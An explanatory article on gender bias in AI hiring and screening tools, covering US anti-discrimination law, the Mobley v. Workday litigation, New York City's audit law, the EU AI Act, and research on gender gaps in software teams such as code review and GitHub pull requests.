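Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on job discrimination, allows two kinds of claim. In a disparate-treatment claim, an applicant argues that the employer treated her worse because of her sex, and she generally has to prove intent. In a disparate-impact claim, intent doesn't matter. The argument has three steps, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991:

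1. The applicants show that a particular practice, such as a screening program, holds back one sex disproportionately.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicants win if they can point to a less harmful alternative that would serve its needs and that it refuses to adopt.

If Amazon had rejected applicants because of its software's star ratings, disparate treatment would have been hard to prove, because nobody there set out to penalise the word "women's". A disparate-impact claim would have needed only the selection rates, and Amazon would have struggled to show that nearly random ratings were related to the job.

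The four-fifths rule is relevant to the first step but does not decide it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Courts also consider statistical significance, and an employer whose impact ratio is below 0.8 can still win at the second step. A balanced final result does not excuse a biased screener. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that applicants can challenge a single step of the hiring process, although the EEOC's guidelines say that agencies will usually not act when the final result is balanced.

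The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on adverse impact from hiring algorithms. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. But the EEOC can demand an employer's records, while a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, so without the agency many gaps in selection rates will probably go undetected.

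Even vigorous enforcement of disparate impact law would miss most of the gaps in the audits. The gap that Karvonen and Marks found when they told GPT-4o to be selective was large enough to start a case. But the typical gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues was under one percentage point, which is too small to notice by comparing selection rates.

### When the software favours women

Title VII protects men on the same terms as women. Some courts used to require extra evidence from members of a majority group, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). A man rejected because of his name therefore has as good a claim as a woman rejected for the same reason.

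Disparate treatment fits such a case better than disparate impact. The Supreme Court has asked whether the employer would have treated the person the same way but for their sex. A paired audit comes close to testing this because it changes only the signal of gender, though it does not prove what happened to one man's application. The law is also unsettled on whose intent counts when a model responds to a name without the employer's knowledge. The applicant can argue that the employer chose the tool and gave it the names. The employer can reply that no person meant to treat men worse, but that argument is much weaker once the employer has seen an audit showing the gap.

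The law also limits how an employer may correct a gap. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of sex. If a screener counts as such a test, a lower cut-off for women is illegal even when the employer only wants to undo a bias in the scores. Even if it does not count as one, rejecting a man and interviewing a woman with a lower score looks like ordinary disparate treatment.

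The law allows narrow exceptions to equal treatment. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court let an employer count sex as one factor in a promotion, under a plan to correct a conspicuous shortage of women in certain jobs. That decision predates the ban on adjusting scores. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court accepted different fitness standards for women and men training as FBI agents, provided the standards were equally demanding given physical differences between the sexes. That reasoning seems hard to apply to a résumé.

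Changing a screener before anyone applies is less legally risky than changing the results afterwards. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing the racial pattern in the results. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. But the Court did not object to employers designing a fair test in advance. By the same logic, a vendor could compare several models and release the one with the smallest gender gap, or stop its screener from marking applicants down for career breaks. Hiding applicants' names is safer still because it treats everyone alike.

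### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case is against a vendor, Workday, rather than an employer. Workday sells software that companies use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued it in a federal court in California in 2023 and says its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday was not deciding whom to hire for itself. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, because it was plausible that customers had handed over to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*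 (2026) summarises both points. If the agent theory holds, applicants could sue one vendor over a model that hundreds of employers use, without first finding out which employers relied on it.

Mobley's original claims concerned race, age and disability. In November 2025 he asked to add three more plaintiffs, along with claims of sex discrimination under Title VII and of sex, race and age discrimination under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. According to HR Dive, Judge Rita Lin allowed the late additions but in March 2026 dismissed certain California claims because the plaintiffs had not explained what the alleged discrimination had to do with California. She gave them until March 27 to correct those claims.

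The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs and controls its tools from its California headquarters, and that the scoring and rejecting happen there. On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin let the California claims, including those about sex, go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe two further points in that order:

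- Workday can be directly liable under California law for its own conduct. The plaintiffs need not show that an employer who used the software is liable.
- Applicants who live elsewhere can rely on California law if the wrongful conduct took place in California.

Executive Order 14281 does not bind state agencies or change state law, so this route could matter more as federal enforcement declines. The judge also narrowed the case by dismissing one plaintiff's new claim of race discrimination and a theory that Workday was liable because it had used the same procedures to hire its own staff. Both went beyond the changes she had permitted.

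None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software treats women and men differently. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that, on a motion to dismiss, the judge asks only whether a claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true, and sums up the March order as "not much, carry on". The court also has yet to decide whether Workday actually acted as an agent, whether its tools are related to the jobs, and whether less harmful alternatives exist.

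The age claims are further along. In 2025 the judge let Mobley notify similarly situated applicants that they could join the age claims. In July 2026 she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether the federal age law allows applicants to bring disparate-impact claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Applicants can't join the sex claims in the same way. But if those claims survive, the plaintiffs could seek Workday's selection rates for women and men at individual employers, data of a kind that hardly any vendor has released.

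### New York City's published audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The law covers only tools that "substantially" assist or replace human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one consideration among several can decide that the law does not apply.

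The employer must make sure that the audit takes place, although a vendor may commission one for its customers. The employer must then publish the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios for women and men, for each racial group and for each combination of sex and race. It must also say how many applicants the audit left out because their sex or race was unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

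If a tool gives scores, the audit doesn't need to use the employer's real cut-off. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large gap near the top. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores:

| | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Interviewed | 5 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.33, favouring men |

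The published ratio would be 1.0, but gaps can widen at high cut-offs, as they did in the experiment by Avery and colleagues.

An audit that pools many employers' records can also hide gaps. An employer may rely on one if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The department does not require the records to come from the same type of job, so opposite gaps in different jobs could cancel out. An employer's own data might also be a tiny part of the total.

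Gerchick and colleagues spent over a year searching for these audits and found 116, in 44 documents, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing women with men alone. This fits the pymetrics records, where few positions had an adverse impact on women. The audits are weak evidence of fairness, however, because employers who expect a bad result have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover their tool.

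The documents also leave out a lot. For 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was for. Customers of HireVue, including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seem to have published results from the same underlying analyses. When there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data, and one audit used scores from a random-number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats anyone.

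In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the missing applicants belonged to it:

selected ÷ (applicants + missing) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

In an example from the city's rule, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), and 250 people are missing from the figures. If all 250 were women, the women's rate would be between 39% and 56%, and their impact ratio would be between 0.81 and 1.17 instead of the published 0.98. In the real audits that reported missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this figure rests on an extreme assumption, and it falls to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the others in sex and race.

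Few employers seem to comply, but the number of violations is unknown. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early search, found only 13 distinct audit reports, according to Gerchick and colleagues. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke it.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city staff checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. It also reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*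 reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

Those 32 companies had all published audits, so the city's review did not cover employers that had published none. The city has since agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, is paid to conduct these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

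Even full compliance would not reveal most of the gaps researchers have found, because the law requires selection rates, not a paired audit.

### California, Illinois and Colorado

Of the three sets of rules, California's are the most useful for measuring a gap. Since October 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which makes it more likely that records will exist when an applicant sues. Courts can also consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, though the rules don't require testing. The rules also state that software that analyses a person's voice or facial expressions may discriminate, including by gender.

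Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and has required them to tell applicants when they use AI. Under an older Illinois law on video interviews, employers who rely solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews must report applicants' race and ethnicity. They don't have to report sex, so those reports can't show a gender gap.

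Colorado's law is the least settled. As passed in 2024, it required developers and employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year. In 2025, amid pressure to rewrite the law, legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026. The 2024 text therefore may not reflect what an employer there must do now.

### Europe's ban on reading emotions at work

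Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers job candidates as well as employees. The exception is narrow under the guidelines, so an employer can't justify general monitoring of stress as a health measure. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

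The ban makes an interview tool that scores smiles illegal whether it misreads women, men or neither, so applying the ban doesn't require anyone to measure a gender gap or decide whose emotion labels are correct. An employer who uploads a video frame from an interview to a general-purpose model and asks how the applicant feels is probably breaking the ban too.

The ban's main limit is the definition of emotion recognition, which covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under the Commission's guidelines, inferring emotions from written text doesn't count. The tools that HireVue and others now sell analyse transcripts, so the ban may not cover them even if they score enthusiasm. It would then not address the errors that Smirnov and colleagues found in software used to analyse men's writing. The Act also doesn't count pain or fatigue as an emotion. Companies may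 still analyse their customers' emotions, but the Act classes systems that do this as high-risk.

### Hiring software has until December 2027

The AI Act also classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine the training data for bias that could lead to discrimination, take steps to correct it, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. An employer that uses such a system will have to tell applicants and assign competent staff to oversee it.

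These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in its Official Journal on July 24, moved the date to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement does not affect the ban on inferring emotions at work, which has applied since February 2, 2025.

Many screeners could stay outside the rules after December 2027. The duties will cover a system already on the market then only if its design later changes significantly. Under the amendment, the date of the first sale counts, so a vendor can keep selling copies of an unchanged system without meeting the duties. Vendors that build screeners on language models often replace the underlying model, so how many of these screeners are covered will depend heavily on whether regulators treat that as a significant change. There is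 a good case that they should, since gender gaps differ so much between models.

It is uncertain whether the duties would expose the gaps in the audits. The Act requires developers to look for bias but specifies no measure or threshold, and it does not require them to publish selection rates. A developer could examine its training data carefully but never test how the finished screener responds to a woman's name. The technical standards could require such a test. Human oversight is a weaker safeguard, because people readily followed biased recommendations in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

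The amendment does remove one obstacle to testing by letting developers and employers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and only where other data isn't enough. European data protection law treats race as sensitive but not sex, so the change will help most with gaps that particularly affect groups such as Black women.

Until the duties start, applicants in the EU can rely on a 2006 directive that forbids direct and indirect sex discrimination in hiring. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Those facts are hard to get because a rejected applicant does not see how the software scored anyone else.

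## How does this differ from gender problems in software development teams?

Bias in a screener leads to unfair treatment of applicants, while bias in a development team affects the team's members. A company can have both problems, but they require different evidence and different remedies.

| | Gender bias in a system | Gender bias in a development team |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Job applicants, and people whose faces, voices or words the software classifies | The team's developers, and people who want to join |
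| Who or what judges them | A model | Colleagues, managers and project owners |
| What researchers measure | Selection rates, callback gaps and error rates | Pay, promotion, participation and reviews of people's code |
| Usual causes | Training data, labels, post-training and cut-offs | Colleagues' expectations, the way work is shared out, and who joins or leaves |
| Who can fix it | The vendor, or the employer that uses the product | The employer or project that runs the team |

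*Gender differences and bias in open source* (Terrell, Kofink et al., 2017) cites two typical figures on software teams. In a 2013 survey of more than 2,000 open-source developers, 11.2% were women. An earlier study found that women in computing and mathematical jobs earned about 88% of what men did. Like raw selection rates, these figures show a gap but not its cause.

Experiments on teams are also harder to run. A researcher can give a model the same résumé under two names thousands of times, but colleagues would notice the repetition. Much of the evidence about teams therefore comes from records of ordinary work.

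### Women's code on GitHub

Terrell and colleagues used records from GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. A programmer who wants to change a project's code submits a pull request, which the project's owners can accept or reject. GitHub doesn't ask for gender, so the researchers looked up users' email addresses on Google+, a social network where many people had stated their gender. This gave them about 3.1 million pull requests from 2010 to 2015, fewer than 5% of them from women.

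Projects accepted 78.7% of the women's requests and 74.6% of the men's, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Easier changes do not explain the women's higher rate. Their median request added 29 lines, compared with 20 for the men, and their requests were slightly less likely to address a problem the project had already listed.

Among outsiders, people with no official role in the project, the gap was much smaller, with 62.1% of women's requests accepted and 60.7% of men's. Pooling insiders and outsiders probably accounts for part of the overall gap, because a larger share of women's requests went to projects where they were already insiders, and insiders' requests usually succeed.

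The researchers then compared users whose profile revealed their gender with users whose profile did not. Among outsiders, the acceptance rate was 12.0% lower for women and 3.8% lower for men when their gender was visible. The researchers also matched requests on features such as size and the author's experience. In the matched data, outsider women and men did about equally well when their gender was hidden, but men did 1.2% better when it was visible.

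Terrell and colleagues suggest that women in open source are more competent on average, perhaps because less competent women drop out or never start, and that women also face some discrimination. They add that their data do not prove that individual bias caused the differences.

Much of the dispute concerns the 2016 preprint, which stressed that women's acceptance rate fell from 71.8% to 62.5% when their gender was visible. Slate Star Codex's *Before You Get Too Excited About That GitHub Study…* (2016) objected that men's rate fell too and that the researchers had not tested whether the two drops differed. They also had not controlled for the size of the changes or corrected for the number of subgroups they examined.

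The journal version addresses some of this by reporting the drop for men and accounting for size in the matching. By a rough calculation from its figures, the difference between the two drops is about seven times its standard error, far more than chance would produce if every request were independent. They aren't, because one programmer can submit hundreds, but the difference is still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

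A harder objection to answer comes from PeerJ's *Conclusions from figure 5 seem inconsistent*, a reader's comment on the preprint, which estimates acceptance rates from a graph. Among outsiders with a visible gender, women were about two percentage points behind men, and among insiders they were about two points ahead. If the first gap is evidence of bias against women, the second should be evidence of bias in their favour. The journal article still concludes that women do better only when people can't identify them as women, which doesn't fit the insiders in that graph.

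Users also choose whether to show a name and photograph, and those who do may differ in other ways from those who don't. A paired audit would avoid this problem. Without one, the GitHub data are good evidence that women's contributions succeed at least as often as men's overall, and weaker evidence of a small penalty for women who are strangers to a project.

### When engineers learn that AI helped

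In an experiment published in 2025, Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu showed 1,026 engineers at a large technology company the same piece of Python code. They told each engineer that a woman or a man had written it, with or without an AI assistant. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the engineers rated the author's competence lower when they believed AI had helped, but did not rate the code itself significantly lower.

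The published averages imply roughly these competence ratings on an 11-point scale, assuming groups of equal size:

| Supposed author | Without AI | With AI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.6 | 5.8 | 0.83 |
| Man | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0.41 |

So a man who had used AI got about the same rating as a woman who hadn't. The drop for women was twice as large, but by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that big between the drops about one time in 11. The evidence that engineers rated women lower overall is much stronger. Gai said in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that male engineers faced no penalty for using AI, but the 0.41-point drop contradicts this.

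Most of the penalty came from engineers who had not used the company's AI assistant themselves. Men in this group rated a woman 1.79 points lower if she had used AI. Engineers who had used it imposed no significant penalty.

The penalty may also discourage people from using AI. After a year, 43% of the company's male engineers and 31% of its female engineers had tried the assistant, although it was already on everyone's computer. In a separate survey, engineers rated how strongly they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding if they used AI. Women averaged 1.96 out of seven and men 1.75. Engineers who expected a penalty were less likely to use the assistant, but the difference between women and men is too small to explain more than a little of the 12-point gap in use.

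The AI penalty may fade as AI becomes familiar. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code labeled with the author's seniority and whether AI had helped. Almost 98% of the engineers used AI to write code. The AI label had no detectable effect, and the margin of error rules out a penalty as large as the one in the 2025 experiment.

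Engineers rated the same code 0.15 standard deviations lower, and its author's competence 0.18 lower, when the author was labeled as junior. The study does not test for gender bias, because the supposed authors had gender-neutral profile pictures and names, such as Pat and Skylar.

*When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report by Seo and Chung, describes a study outside engineering in which British evaluators saw identical CVs written with AI. The evaluators were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's.

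### Does hiding the author help?

Employers can hide an author's name from code reviewers, much as they can hide an applicant's name from a screener. Google has tried this because of what it calls pushback, meaning unnecessary conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) found in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* that the amount of pushback varied with the author's gender, race and age. According to Butler and colleagues, women received more pushback than men across more than two million reviews, even after the analysis accounted for seniority and length of service.

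Google asked 300 developers to review code without seeing the author's name. *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) reports that these reviews took about as long as usual and were about as good. This shows that anonymous review is practical, but not that it reduces the gender gap in pushback. Reviewers can also sometimes guess who wrote the code.

Hiding names can't help if the bias arises in conversation. Craig and Van Effenterre (2025) analysed 60,000 practice interviews on a platform for software engineers. Interviewers rated the quality of women's code 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for an objective measure of quality. When evaluators judged code without a live conversation, there was no gender gap, whether or not they knew the programmer's gender. The gap grew with longer personal interaction,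 and giving interviewers automated performance scores did not reduce it.

This fits the 2025 experiment, where engineers also rated the quality of women's and men's code about the same, according to HR Reporter, although they rated the women as less competent.

### Do male-dominated teams build biased software?

In recent audits, most language models slightly favour women when judging résumés. This doesn't fit a popular explanation for biased software, that men build software that favours men. Seo and Chung write that women are only a fraction of the AI workforce and have little say in what gets automated, and a team with more women might still have noticed the bias sooner, or avoided it.

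Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the explanation directly. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers, 71% of them men, to write a program that predicts people's maths ability from biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores on a standardised test the researchers knew. They also ran a paired audit of each program, changing only the person's gender.

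They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Training data | Help given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sample | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative sample | None | Less bias |
| Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because they varied less |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the sample | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those given only the reminder |

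The conference abstract of *Biased Programmers?* calls the biased sample a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. This sample was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more to incentives.

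The reminder could improve accuracy without removing bias. For example, suppose a woman's true score is 260, and three engineers' programs predict 230, 250 and 270. If the programs predict 240, 250 and 260 after a reminder, the typical error is smaller, but the average prediction is still 10 points too low.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased programs if they were female or if they showed less implicit bias on a test linking gender and careers. Yet VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, is nearly the opposite of what they found.

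The engineers' gender did matter in another way. Two men's programs tended to make errors about the same people, so averaging their predictions corrected fewer errors than averaging a man's and a woman's. If two programs are equally accurate, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

where σ² is the variance of each program's error and ρ is the correlation between the two. Suppose each program's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it to about 17 points, and with no correlation to about 14.

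This is a good argument for mixed teams, but it is about accuracy. If both programs score women 10 points too low, their average score for women will also be 10 points too low.

The experiment is a limited test of teams. It included only about 115 women, so it could have missed a modest difference in bias. The engineers also worked alone on data that the researchers had chosen. In a company, the team often decides which data to collect, and a mixed team might choose better data. The result shows that women given poor data do not reliably correct it, but a team's make-up could still matter in other ways.

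### Where the two problems meet

Automated screening tools help decide who joins technical teams. Amazon's abandoned tool favoured men for software jobs, while the interview tool that Avery and colleagues tested scored women higher for technology jobs. Such tools can therefore raise or lower the share of men on a team.

Language models may also influence whom employers look for. *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) gave 114 LinkedIn job advertisements to GPT-5 and asked it to describe the ideal candidate for each. GPT-5 described 71% of the candidates as men, including every candidate for operations, technical and manufacturing jobs, and described every candidate for human resources jobs as a woman. A recruiter who used these descriptions to search for candidates might overlook a qualified female engineer, though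 the study doesn't show that GPT-5 would reject her.

Software can also reproduce and reinforce a team's habits. *Systemic Gender Inequities in Who Reviews Code* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker et al., 2023) found that the median female software engineer at Google reviewed 162 code changes in 2019, compared with 215 for the median man. The gap was 16.8% after adjusting for factors such as role, seniority and team. One cause was that engineers tended to choose men to review their code, and a program that recommended reviewers amplified this bias. To fix the problem, Google would have to examine both the program and how engineers choose reviewers.

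It is unclear whether reviewing less code harms women. In a survey, 178 Google engineers named code review most often as a task that takes a lot of time and does little for their performance ratings. But reviewers also learn from other people's code and can show their expertise.

A team can also affect whether its product is biased, because its members choose the data, the labels and the tests. They can train a screener on past hiring decisions or on later job performance. They can accept annotators' emotion labels or check whether the annotators apply the same standard to women's and men's smiles. They can test each job separately or publish only a ratio pooled across jobs. Women and men can both make poor choices here, so a gender-balanced team is not evidence of a fair product, and the employer still has to test it.

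An unfair team can still build a fair product. For example, a company could sell a résumé screener that passes every audit while paying its female engineers less than men for the same work.

An unfair team can also lead a company to replace a fair screener with an unfair one. Suppose a company hires 50 women and 50 men with a screener that treats them equally, but colleagues give the women's code more pushback and more women leave. Five years later, 20 of the women and 40 of the men remain. If the company then trains a new screener to find applicants who resemble its current staff, as pymetrics did for its clients, two-thirds of the positive examples will be men, and the screener could learn to prefer men.
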